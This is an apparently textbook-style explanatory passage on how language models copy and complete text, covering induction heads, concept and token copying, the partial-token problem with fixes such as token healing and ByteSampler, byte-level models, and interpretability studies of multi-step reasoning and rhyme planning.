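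Other heads attend to tokens based on their position. A previous-token head attends to the token immediately before the current one, whatever it is, which lets the model use the last two tokens instead of one. Elhage and colleagues often saw such heads but saw none that attended two tokens back. They suggest that two previous-token heads in different layers can together move information two positions, with the first copying a token one position to the right and the second copying it one position further.

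### Copying a name that has appeared before

In models with two attention layers, Elhage and colleagues found a more powerful way to copy, which they called an induction head. It completes the pattern A B … A with B, and it depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Here is how the two heads complete the name in "Mr Dursley met Mrs D":

1. The previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of urs now carries a mark that means "preceded by _D".
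2. At the last position, the induction head forms a query from the current token, _D. It forms its keys from the marks, so the query matches the key at urs.
3. The head copies the identity of urs to the last position, which raises the logit of urs.

With invented scores, the induction head's attention looks like this:

| Token | Mark from the previous-token head | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
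| _Mr | none | 0 | 0.017 |
| _D | _Mr | 0 | 0.017 |
| urs | _D | 4 | 0.901 |
| ley | urs | 0 | 0.017 |
| _met | ley | 0 | 0.017 |
| _Mrs | _met | 0 | 0.017 |
| _D (current) | _Mrs | 0 | 0.017 |

Suppose pair statistics alone give a logit of 3 to iaz (as in "Diaz"), 2 to ylan (as in "Dylan") and 0 to urs. If these are the only candidates, urs has a probability of 3.5%. If full attention to a token adds 5 to its logit, urs gains 4.5 and its probability rises to 77%. After the program adds urs to the text, the process repeats. The query now comes from urs and matches the mark at ley, so the head copies ley.

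In the formula for GPT-2's first layer, the term that depended on both tokens compared the current token with the token at position j. Here the previous-token head has added the embedding of the token before j to that position, so the score contains a new term:

$$e_i\,W\,e_{j-1}^{T}$$

W now also includes the matrices of the previous-token head. In an induction head, this term is large when the two tokens are the same. The model needs two layers for this because the position of urs initially contains no information about the _D before it.

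The mechanism works even when the name is new to the model. Elhage and colleagues gave their model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads still attended to the right tokens. When there is no earlier match, the heads attend to the first token of the text and add almost nothing.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then argued that these heads do much more than copy names. They studied 34 models during training and measured in-context learning, which they defined as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In-context learning improved sharply early in training, when induction heads appeared. When the team changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different point in training, the improvement shifted to that point too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced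 in-context learning. For large models, the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning was only correlational.

That broader claim now looks doubtful for at least one kind of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that a different set of heads is mainly responsible for learning a task from a few examples. The evidence that induction heads help models copy text is stronger. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested eight small open models and found induction heads in all of them, and removing the strongest one impaired copying. Larger models spread copying over more heads. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters had 13 to 15 induction heads, while models with a separate copying component had four and copied better.

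### How induction heads form in training

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, asked when these heads appear. They trained small models from scratch, varying the batch size B (how many chunks of text the model sees per weight update) and the context size C (how many tokens are in a chunk). The number of updates before induction heads emerged followed a simple formula:

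$$\text{updates}=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

For batches of 16 chunks of 1,024 tokens each, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by 23%, but the model needs 55% more tokens. Model size made no significant difference, and the formula held from 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

Induction heads form only if copying gives the right next token often enough. Aoyama and colleagues measured how often by generating training text in which they controlled how often tokens recurred and how often a recurring token was followed by the same token as before. When 10% of tokens were recurrences, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time. When it followed only 10% of the time, the heads never formed, however often tokens recurred.

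Split words make such repetition more common. A second mention of "Dursley" repeats two pairs of tokens, _D urs and urs ley, even if the words around the name are different. Aoyama and colleagues point out that subword tokens inflate the number of repeated pairs, and that whole-word tokens might give different results. They didn't test this, but split names may be part of the reason models learn to copy.

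*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studied how induction heads form during training. Its simplified two-layer model received a list of items, each followed by a label, and had to give the label of one item. Three numbers were enough to describe the finished induction head: how strongly the first layer attends to the previous token, how strongly the second layer matches items, and how strongly the output copies the result.

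The model learned these steps in reverse order during training. An untrained attention layer returns an average of everything in the context. That average includes the right label, so copying the average to the output helps a little from the start. Matching becomes useful next, because each label's position already contains a little information about its item. The model learns to attend precisely to the previous token last.

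In this toy task, training time grew with the square of the number of item-label pairs. In the experiments on ordinary text, however, longer contexts reduced the number of updates needed. This is probably because a longer list in the toy task only adds distractors, while a longer stretch of ordinary text also gives the model more predictions to learn from and more repeated pairs.

Models learn to copy early in training, but the heads that do the copying may change later. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed three models with about a billion active parameters and found induction heads within the first 0.3% to 2% of training. Of all the heads that were induction heads either at that early stage or at the end of training, only about a third were induction heads at both points.

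### Copying tokens and copying words

The induction head in the Dursley example copies one token at a time. That can't explain how a model translates a list of words, because the French term for potatoes may have four pieces and the English term only two. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second set of heads that copy whole words or names. They call these concept induction heads, and the heads that copy single tokens token induction heads.

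To separate the two, they used prompts like this one. A series of random tokens ends with "waxwing", split into w + ax + wing. After a line break, the same random tokens appear again, followed by w, and the model should continue with ax. In a corrupted version, different random tokens replace everything before the line break, so there is no earlier "waxwing" to copy.

The team then took a single head's output at the last random token before the final w and patched it from the intact run into the corrupted one. A head that copies only the next token would help with w at this point, and w is already in the prompt. If the patch makes ax more likely, the head has probably passed on the whole word. The concept-copying score averages this effect over 1,024 names and other terms:

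$$\text{score}=\text{average of}\;\big[P(\text{second piece}\mid\text{patched})-P(\text{second piece}\mid\text{corrupted})\big]$$

To measure token copying, the researchers replaced the word with random tokens and measured the effect on the next token. The heads that scored high for token copying were largely different from those that scored high for concept copying. As a check, the researchers tested whether heads could pass on the second token of a random sequence. This effect was at most a third as large as it was for real terms, so the concept heads don't simply copy several tokens at once.

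The two kinds of heads also attend to different places. When Llama-2-7B is about to repeat "windowpane", split into window + p + ane, its token heads attend to window and its concept heads attend to ane. Detokenization puts the representation of the whole word at its last piece. Some heads attend to both places.

Next, Feucht and colleagues removed the heads with the highest scores by replacing their outputs with average values. Llama-2-7B then had to continue lists of ten words:

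| Task | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translations, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Copying random tokens | Little change | Copying fails |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

The model can still copy English words when either set of heads is removed, because the other set can copy them. Random tokens have no meaning to copy, so copying them depends on the token heads. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, but the effect of removing token heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9B. The separation between the two sets of heads was also weaker for single-token words.

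With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7B paraphrased sentences it should have copied. It changed "my comments to his lines" into "my comments on his lines" and left out "not without pleasure". When asked to repeat a Python loop, Llama-3-8B wrote a one-line expression that did the same thing. The concept heads had preserved the meaning but not the exact wording.

The concept heads' output doesn't seem tied to one language either. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7B was translating "child" from Spanish into Italian, and patched them into a run translating another word from Japanese into Chinese. The model tended to write the Chinese word for "child". Patching the outputs of a related group, called function vector heads, changed the language but kept the word.

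A follow-up, *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025), used the weights of both kinds of heads to separate meaning from spelling. With the model's vectors transformed by the concept heads' weights, sums like Athens − Greece + China gave the right answer (Beijing) 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the raw vectors. The token heads' weights worked for sums about word form, such as coding − code + dance = dancing.

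A model can therefore complete a repeated "Dursley" in two ways. It can copy "urs" and then "ley", or it can retrieve the whole name from the position of the earlier "ley" and work out the pieces from that. If one method fails, the other may still produce the name.

### Finishing a word that has not appeared before

Induction heads can't help complete a word that hasn't appeared earlier in the text. To continue "her unh" with "appiness", the model has to use knowledge of English stored in its weights during training. The usual view is that MLPs hold most of this knowledge and attention brings together the tokens needed to use it.

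Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, tested this division in a small two-layer model. In their training data, a trigger token was followed half the time by a token the model could copy from earlier in the sequence, and half the time by a generic token that was the same in every sequence. The model first learned to predict the generic token. When they then removed the second layer's MLP, the model chose the copied token about 98% of the time. So the MLP had stored the generic association, and attention did the copying.

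Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pythia-1B. After "Madrid is located in", the model gave "the" a probability of 0.499 and "Spain" 0.079. "The" is a common word after "in", while predicting "Spain" depends on the earlier word "Madrid". When the researchers simplified some of the MLP weights by keeping only the strongest patterns in each matrix, the probability of "the" fell to 0.027 and that of "Spain" rose to 0.300.

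But the division isn't strict. In *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the MLP from the layer with the strongest induction head harmed copying about as much as removing the head, or more. Removing a whole MLP is a drastic change, so this doesn't prove that the MLP does the copying, but the heads clearly don't work alone. The pattern that begins "Knesset" after "Israel" came from a model with no MLPs, so attention can store some knowledge about new words too.

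None of these experiments directly tests how a model finishes a new word from several fragments. Chen and colleagues studied predictions of whole words, and Chang and Bergen studied predictions from one token. Busigin and Pinter studied fragments, but they looked at how a model represents a word that is already complete. Their results suggest that attention would bring "un" to the position of "h" and an MLP would turn the combination into a prediction of "appiness". Researchers could check this on words that appear nowhere earlier in the text by patching each component at the position of "h" and measuring the probability of "appiness".

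### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

Attention weights show where a head attends, but not why. In the Dursley example, the induction head gives urs a weight of 0.901 and then predicts urs. It attends to urs because of the mark left by the previous-token head, and without that head the attention would go elsewhere. Elhage and colleagues use induction heads as an example of how attention patterns can be both informative and misleading.

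A high weight can also have almost no effect. In the final versions of Xu's three models, between 52% and 81% of heads attended mostly to the first token of the text, often when there was nothing useful to copy. What a head copies from a token depends on both the token's weight and its value vector. Suppose the first token has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1, and urs has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5. Multiplying gives 0.09 and 0.5, so urs supplies about 85% of the total despite its low weight. Feucht and colleagues adjusted their attention scores in this way.

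Even the adjusted scores show only how much information a head moves, and later layers may not use that information or may cancel it out. Attention patterns can also make an important head look irrelevant. Xu found early induction heads that later began attending to previous copies of the current token instead of the tokens right after those copies. Their attention patterns no longer matched those of induction heads, but removing them still harmed copying. Other former induction heads now attended mostly to the first token and no longer mattered for copying.

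## What goes wrong when the text stops in the middle of a token?

A model can continue "her unh" with "appiness" because the tokenizer splits "unhappiness" at that point, so the model saw the same pieces in training. But when a prompt stops partway through something that is normally a single token, the model often gives the obvious continuation a tiny probability. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the partial token problem.

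Given the prompt "natural language processin", almost any reader would add a g, but Llama 3.2 1B gives g a probability of only 0.002. The tokenizer splits the unfinished word into _process + in, while the finished word is always the single token _processing. In training, g therefore never came after _process + in, so the model treats those two tokens as strong evidence that the word is not "processing".

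The chain rule shows the size of the effect. Both ways of writing the full phrase start with _natural and _language, which together have a probability of about 6.05 × 10⁻⁸. The rest differs:

$$\text{\_processing:}\quad 6.05\times10^{-8}\times0.788=4.77\times10^{-8}$$

$$\text{\_process + in + g:}\quad 6.05\times10^{-8}\times(1.35\times10^{-5})\times0.00193=1.58\times10^{-15}$$

The two sequences spell the same text, but the first is 30 million times as likely. Once a user has typed "processin", the text already follows the second sequence, so only the last factor in that sequence's probability still matters.

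A longer prompt can make the right answer less likely. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that OLMo2-1B gives `_world` a probability of 3% after "Hello", but gives `ld` only 0.05% after "Hello wor".

Better training wouldn't help. Phan, Amos and colleagues (2024) show this with a toy case in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*. Suppose that in strings of A and B, an A is followed by another A 70% of the time. The vocabulary contains AA, A and B. The tokenizer turns every pair of As into AA, so another A can never follow the single token A. Given the prompt "A", a perfectly trained model therefore gives another A a probability of 0, when the correct probability is 70%.

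### Why English and chat mostly escape

Before merging anything, most tokenizers split the text at spaces and attach each space to the word after it. Tokens then can't run from one word into the next, so a prompt that ends with a complete word also ends at a token boundary. A prompt that ends with a space stops partway through a token, because the space would normally be the first character of the next word's token. Users are often told to leave that space out.

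Chat programs put a special marker between the user's message and the reply. No token can cross the marker, so the reply always starts with a new token, even if the message breaks off in the middle of a word.

Other kinds of text lack this protection. Chinese has no spaces between words, and 是一个 ("is a") can be a single token, so a prompt that ends with the complete word 是 ("is") stops inside that token. German builds long words out of short ones. "Eigelb" (egg yolk) consists of "Ei" and "gelb", but a tokenizer may cut it into _E + igel + b. In Python, the three punctuation marks at the end of "def main():" form one token.

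Xu and colleagues measured how often this could happen. They used software to split 1,000 entries each from Chinese and German Wikipedia into words, then counted the word boundaries that fell inside a token. For code, they counted the punctuation marks that ended inside a token.

| Tokenizer | Chinese | German | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 20.0% | 6.5% | 68.1% |
| Llama 3 | 24.5% | 37.8% | 68.1% |
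| Hunyuan | 24.9% | 37.2% | 66.3% |
| OLMo 2 | 14.9% | 8.1% | 68.1% |
| Gemma | 14.1% | 3.4% | 25.1% |

A larger Chinese vocabulary doesn't necessarily help. Hunyuan has about ten times as many Chinese tokens as Llama 3 but nearly the same rate. The figures for code don't include another common case, in which a programmer pauses in the middle of a name and the editor uses the model to complete it.

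### A simple copying task

To measure how much this hurts performance, Xu and colleagues asked models to repeat a sentence, which should be trivial. Each prompt contains the sentence, the instruction, and the beginning of the repetition, which stops at the end of a word but inside a token. For comparison, they also cut each prompt back to the previous token boundary.

With the shorter prompts, Qwen3-32B continued the Chinese sentences correctly in 93.9% of 2,304 cases. With the longer prompts, its accuracy fell to 15.4%, even though they include one more piece of the answer. The probability of the correct next token fell by about three orders of magnitude. Accuracy dropped from 89.5% to 16.4% in German and from 88.5% to 5.1% in code. Every model tested lost between 61 and 96 percentage points in each of these three areas.

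Many of the wrong continuations were near misses. One German sentence contained "Steinstufen" (stone steps), but after "Stein" the model wrote "platten", producing "Steinplatten" (stone slabs). In code, models added a space or skipped a character.

Copying fails even though the whole sentence is in the prompt, possibly because the induction heads have nothing to match. If the sentence contains 是一个 as one token, the separate token 是 at the end of the prompt has no earlier copy. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. Accuracy also fell by 31 to 71 points when the models had to translate a sentence or complete a program from a description.

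Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and often did worse. Xu and colleagues suspect that larger models have learned more thoroughly how the tokenizer splits words, and so give g a lower probability after _process + in. This hypothesis agrees with the toy case, where the perfect model makes the worst possible prediction. One could instead vary how text is split during training. DeepSeek did this with some punctuation tokens when it trained V3, but published no comparison to show whether it helped.

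### Token healing

The simplest remedy is to undo the forced boundary just before generating. Token healing does this in three steps:

1. Remove the last token from the prompt and keep a record of its text.
2. Let the model choose the next token, but allow only tokens that agree with the removed text.
3. Once the new tokens cover that text, continue as usual.

If the prompt ends in "是", this method removes "是" and allows every token that starts with it, including "是一个". But removing one token isn't always enough. In "processin", removing "in" leaves "_process", and the model still can't choose "_processing". The method would have to remove two tokens, and there is no general rule for how many to remove.

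Going back further can also reduce accuracy. Hayase and colleagues cut English texts at random characters and had OLMo2-1B predict the next character. Without any remedy, the model was right 29.5% of the time. Going back one token raised this to 71.6% and two tokens to 76.3%, but four tokens gave 75.4%. They think that when the model has to rewrite a longer stretch under constraints, it often splits the text in unusual ways that harm its predictions.

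### Adding up all the possibilities

Exact methods don't guess how far to go back. They consider every canonical token sequence that could have produced the prompt, including sequences whose last token extends past its end. Phan and colleagues call these the cover of the prompt. The probability that the next character is c is then

$$P(c\mid\text{prompt})=\frac{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{cover}(\text{prompt}+c)}P(t)}{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{cover}(\text{prompt})}P(t)}$$

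For "natural language processin", the cover includes the sequences that end in _processing and in _process + in. After _natural and _language, their probabilities are 0.788 and 0.0000135. Only _processing continues with g, because _process + in + g isn't canonical. Counting just these two sequences, the probability of g is 0.788/(0.788 + 0.0000135), or about 0.99998, compared with 0.002 from the ordinary method.

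The cover is hard to find quickly. For random 100-character passages, Hayase and colleagues estimated that a search that also included non-canonical sequences would process about 2 × 10³⁰ tokens, compared with 23.5 for ordinary generation.

Phan and colleagues search backwards from the end of the prompt. For each place where the last token could start, they list the vocabulary entries that begin with the rest of the prompt, tokenize everything before that place normally, and discard combinations that aren't canonical. In their example, the prompt "yummy" has three covering sequences: yum + my, yum + myu, and yum + m + yum. Token healing would remove my and could find the first two, but it would miss the third because its last token starts at the final y.

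ByteSampler, the method of Hayase and colleagues, builds a tree of possible token sequences from left to right. In byte-pair encoding, a sequence is canonical exactly when every pair of neighbouring tokens in it is canonical, so the program can drop a branch at the first non-canonical pair. Beyond a certain distance from the end of the prompt, only one tokenization is possible, so the tree has a single trunk with a few short branches at the end. The program picks one branch at random, weighted by probability, and then generates whole tokens as usual.

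This adds very little work. For the passages of 100 characters, ByteSampler processed 24.2 tokens on average. The method of Phan and colleagues needed 73.0, or 25.6 when it reused earlier results. On the copying task, Xu and colleagues got these accuracies with Qwen3-32B:

| Prompt and remedy | Chinese | German | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt cut back to a token boundary | 93.9% | 89.5% | 88.5% |
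| Prompt stops inside a token | 15.4% | 16.4% | 5.1% |
| Same, with token healing | 99.1% | 83.2% | 94.1% |
| Same, with ByteSampler | 100% | 100% | 100% |

ByteSampler ran the model about one more time per prompt than ordinary generation. With prompts that stop mid-token, it did even better than ordinary generation did with prompts that end at a token boundary, because the longer mid-token prompts include an extra piece of the answer that it can use.

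These methods are not quite exact, because they ignore non-canonical sequences, which a real model gives some probability. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) describes this probability as typically small, and the effect on predictions seems small too. On English text, OLMo2-1B scored 0.85 bits per character (lower is better) when it predicted whole tokens from a proper boundary. When it predicted single characters from arbitrary positions, it scored 0.87 with ByteSampler and 6.94 without a remedy.

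Exact methods are especially useful for code editors, where the model has to fill a gap at the cursor. On a test of this task, Phan and colleagues improved CodeLlama-7b's results by 18% in a prompt format that often stops inside a token. But they predicted every byte separately, which takes more steps than predicting tokens, and their program used a lot of memory. A program that only needs to get past the end of the prompt can switch back to normal generation after the first token.

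### Reading unusual splits is easier than writing them

The copying results seem to conflict with the evidence that models can rebuild words from almost any pieces. Zheng and colleagues tested this ability on 20 benchmarks by splitting the prompts at random or into single characters. The table shows how much of their normal performance three instruction-tuned models kept (these are models with further training in answering requests):

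| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models wrote their answers in normal tokens, however strange the prompt's tokens were. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) likewise notes that models generate mostly canonical sequences. A model can recognise "processin" from the pieces _process + in, but to finish the word it has to write g next, which would create a sequence that the tokenizer never produces.

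Base models have only learned to continue text, so nothing separates the text they read from the text they write. Given a request split into single characters, one base model began its answer with "I aam glade tio hear". It apparently understood the request, because it went on to write about guests at home, which was the topic. Zheng and colleagues suspected that models take unusual splits for misspellings, and tested this with Llama-3.1-8B. The base model could repeat an oddly split word correctly 90.8% of the time. But when shown an oddly split word and a misspelled one and asked which contained a spelling mistake, it was right only 48.2% of the time, about the same as guessing. The instruction-tuned version scored 92.0% and 55.8% on the same tasks.

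So both versions seem to process the prompt as text full of mistakes. The base model continues in the same style, while the instruction-tuned one has learned to reply fluently to whatever the user writes. The marker between the turns is essential for these fluent replies. When Zheng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on instructions and replies in a chat format, 79% of the words it wrote after such prompts were common English words. This fell to 7% when they trained it on the same data without a format separating the instructions from the replies.

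Unusual splits can even improve a model's accuracy. When text was split into single characters, Llama-3.1-8B counted letters correctly 73.5% of the time instead of 66.5%, and chose the right description of a piece of code 82.9% of the time instead of 68.6%.

### What models know about their tokens' letters

Models learn a good deal about how their tokens are spelled from their training text. One likely reason is that related words often have unrelated tokens. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer has a single token for "dictionary" but splits "dictionaries" into _diction + aries, so knowing the letters helps a model connect the two words.

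*Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) asked models to spell single tokens letter by letter. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.4% of them completely right and Amber-6.7B 58.9%, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because each model spelled tokens from its own vocabulary. All the models named the first letter correctly more than 94% of the time, but accuracy fell for later letters.

Newer models can spell words but still have trouble changing the letters in them. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, tested Qwen3.8-27B on CUTE, a set of exercises with letters and words. When it had to answer directly, the model spelled every word correctly but inserted letters correctly only 21.2% of the time and replaced them correctly 37.2% of the time. Its average score across all the exercises rose from 75.2% to 89.4% when it could reason in writing first. Writing a word out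 letter by letter gives each letter its own token, which the model can then work with.

### Would single bytes solve the problem?

A model that uses one token per byte has only one way to tokenize any text, so a prompt can't stop in the middle of a token. Zhang and colleagues turned Qwen3.8-27B into such a model by cutting its vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384 and training it further. When it answered directly, its accuracy on the CUTE benchmark rose from 75.2% to 84.0%, and its accuracy at inserting letters rose from 21.2% to 44.2%. Its CUTE accuracy rose only from 89.4% to 91.2% when it wrote out its reasoning.

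The new model wrote Chinese at about a quarter of the original speed, because each step produces one byte and a Chinese character usually takes three. It also lost some information about Chinese characters. Its accuracy at picking the character that sounds the same as a given one fell from 96.5% to 57.5%. And because the model can stop partway through a character, the program has to block byte sequences that don't form valid text.

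Many byte-level models save time by grouping bytes into patches before the main layers process them, which could bring back the partial token problem. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bolmo* that a tokenizer looks ahead when it places boundaries, so it may end a token after "Wor" in "Wor!" but not in "World!". Their model, Bolmo, looks one byte ahead in the prompt to place its patches in a similar way. If the prompt stops at "Wor", the text doesn't determine whether a patch should end there. Minixhofer and colleagues believe that models with patches can avoid the partial token problem, while Hayase and colleagues warn that some designs may have a version of it. The copying task would be an easy way to test whether they do.

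Byte-level models don't necessarily spell better either. Bolmo 7B, a byte-level model built from the subword model Olmo 3, scored 78.6% on CUTE, compared with 56.9% for Olmo 3. But three earlier byte-level models of similar size scored between 50.8% and 54.2%. Part of Bolmo's lead comes from training data that included exercises like those in CUTE, though it stayed ahead even after Olmo 3 had trained on the same data.

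In a closer comparison, *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) trained a byte model and a subword model, each with 350 million parameters, on the same data. The byte model manipulated characters better, the subword model did better at recalling facts and on two multiple-choice tests, and they tied on the other tests. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) reports that byte-level models still struggle to match subword models in training efficiency and performance, and that leading models use subwords almost exclusively.

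## How does completing a word differ from logical inference?

A model that continues "her unh" with "appiness" has found a likely continuation, but the text could also continue with "ealthy diet". In a logical inference, the conclusion has to be true if the premises are. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) gives this example: all pilots are people, all people are blond, therefore all pilots are blond. The conclusion is false, but the argument is valid because the conclusion follows from the premises.

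Validity depends only on the form of the argument, which here is "all A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are C". The argument stays valid whatever words replace the letters, even if we swap the two premises or add another.

A language model's next-token probabilities, by contrast, can shift with any change to the text. Still, logical inference and next-token prediction can give the same output. After "All men are humans. All humans are mortal. Therefore, all men are", the word "mortal" is both the valid conclusion and a very likely next word. A model could predict it because the sentence is common in its training text, because it favours the term that has appeared only once, or because it tracks how the terms connect. The output alone doesn't show which, so researchers have to vary the text or examine the model's internal computations.

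### Choosing between two names

Most people would complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This looks like elimination: the drink went to one of the two, John gave it, and people don't give drinks to themselves, so it went to Mary. (The text doesn't actually state that nobody else was there.) Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small does it. This early model, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, preferred the right name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. Three groups of heads do most of the work:

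1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John", or to the token after it, and record that the name is a repeat and where it appeared before. Some of these are induction heads, which here detect a repetition instead of copying.
2. At the last word, "to", a second group fetches this record and adds it to the queries of the third group, which then attend less to "John".
3. The third group, the name movers, attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it, which raises its logit.

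This example uses invented numbers and counts the two mentions of John as one. Suppose a name mover starts with a score of 2 for each name, so each gets half the attention. If the second group lowers John's score by 3, Mary gets 95% of the attention and John 5%. If full attention adds 4 to a name's logit, Mary's logit rises by 3.8 and John's by 0.2, which makes Mary about 37 times as likely as John. Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 between the two logits, or odds of about 35 to 1.

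To test the second step, the researchers ran the model on the same sentence with three unrelated names, then gave the name movers the second group's output from that run in place of its original output. The name movers' attention moved back towards the first "John". The full circuit has 26 heads, and it reproduced 87% of the logit difference when they replaced all other heads' outputs with averages. This account is incomplete, though. When they disabled the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

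The circuit responds to which name is repeated, while real elimination would depend on who gave the drink. In the original sentence, John is both the repeated name and the giver. Wang and colleagues separated the two by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the milk. This sentence has no bearing on who receives the milk, but it means both names are repeated, and GPT-2 small preferred "John" 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the errors. The 23% error rate is weak evidence about today's much larger models, but the experiment shows that a simple cue can produce the same answers as elimination when the text doesn't separate the two.

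### Intermediate steps inside a larger model

The best-known evidence of intermediate steps in a larger model comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic published in March 2025. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They trained a second network to imitate its MLPs using 30 million "features", units that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. They then traced which features had influenced one another in producing a given output.

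One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". To check this in the real model, the team suppressed the Dallas features. The Texas features weakened, and the model named other state capitals. When the team suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain that answer, but the team also found direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both the two-step route and the shortcut.

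Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captures only a small part of what the model does. They call their examples existence proofs. The Dallas case shows that a model can take an intermediate step, but not how often it does.

Other studies suggest that a model's ability to combine two facts without writing out the steps depends a lot on how it learned them. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) found that Gemma-2-27B also seems to infer an unstated country before naming its capital. But in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts that the models could not have memorised beforehand, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and, separately, "Hay was born in Showing". The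 models recalled each fact, but did no better than chance when they had to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse without writing anything first.

One possible cause of the failure was the order of the layers. A model can only look up Hay's birthplace after it has found Hay, so the first fact has to be stored in an earlier layer than the second. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and accuracy should be around 50%. Llama 3 8B also still failed after being trained to store the first facts in the lower layers and the second facts in the middle ones. The models did succeed when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They also often succeeded when one fact was invented and the other was ordinary knowledge, as in "Who created Kevin's favourite programming language?" A logical rule, by contrast, combines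 any two premises that fit, wherever they came from.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A model that outputs one token at a time may still compute something about later tokens. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a next line ending in "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the team suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". In 25 other poems, they added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the new line ended with that word 70% of the time. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because their tool missed them in the rest or because the model doesn't always plan.

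The evidence for planning is weaker in open models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word causes it both to write that word and to prepare for it in the words that come before. Qwen-3 14B can do this over a very short distance. After "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" raise the probability of "an" over "a", and setting them to zero makes "an" less likely. In couplets, the same model mostly retrieves the rhyme near the end of the second line. When Hanna and Ameisen steered the larger models towards a different rhyme, the last word matched it about 40% of the time. However, the words before it did no more to prepare for the new rhyme than the original words did.

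Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that models can also store the rhyme at the line break without using what is stored there. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. Replacing the vector there with one from a poem with a different rhyme had a large effect only in Gemma-3-27B, which switched to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. The other models, with up to 70 billion parameters, took the rhyme from the last word of the first line when generating the rhyming word. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning in 23 open models, but it looks for the rhyme at the end of the first line, which may include that last word.

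Choosing "rabbit" in advance and writing towards it is a form of working backwards from a goal, but it isn't logical inference, because "habit" would have been just as valid.

### Pattern matching or inference?

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) ask whether models are sophisticated pattern matchers or have learned algorithms that mirror deduction. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) say in their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* that it is still controversial whether models reason as people do. The name-choosing circuit supports the pattern-matching view, while the switch from Texas to California supports the view that models have learned such algorithms. Logic problems can test the two views more directly, because researchers can write them with arbitrary letters that give a model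 no familiar sentence to recall.

Kim and colleagues gave GPT-2 medium syllogisms like "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The model initially favors B, because B followed "all A are" earlier. A head in a middle layer then gathers information about the repeated B and lowers its logit, and later heads move information about C to the final position. GPT-2 small does something very similar with Mary and John.

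The same circuit works with different letters and different forms of argument. Kim and colleagues found it necessary and sufficient for every valid form they tested on which the model was at least 60% accurate. When they replaced the letters with real words, heads that carry world knowledge also affected the result. They conclude that the mechanism transfers to new content but isn't an abstract logical rule.

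Suppressing the repeated term could also lead to an invalid conclusion. From "all cats are animals" and "all dogs are animals", it would remove "animals" and leave "all cats are dogs". These tests of the circuit used valid forms, so they don't show whether the model would make this mistake.

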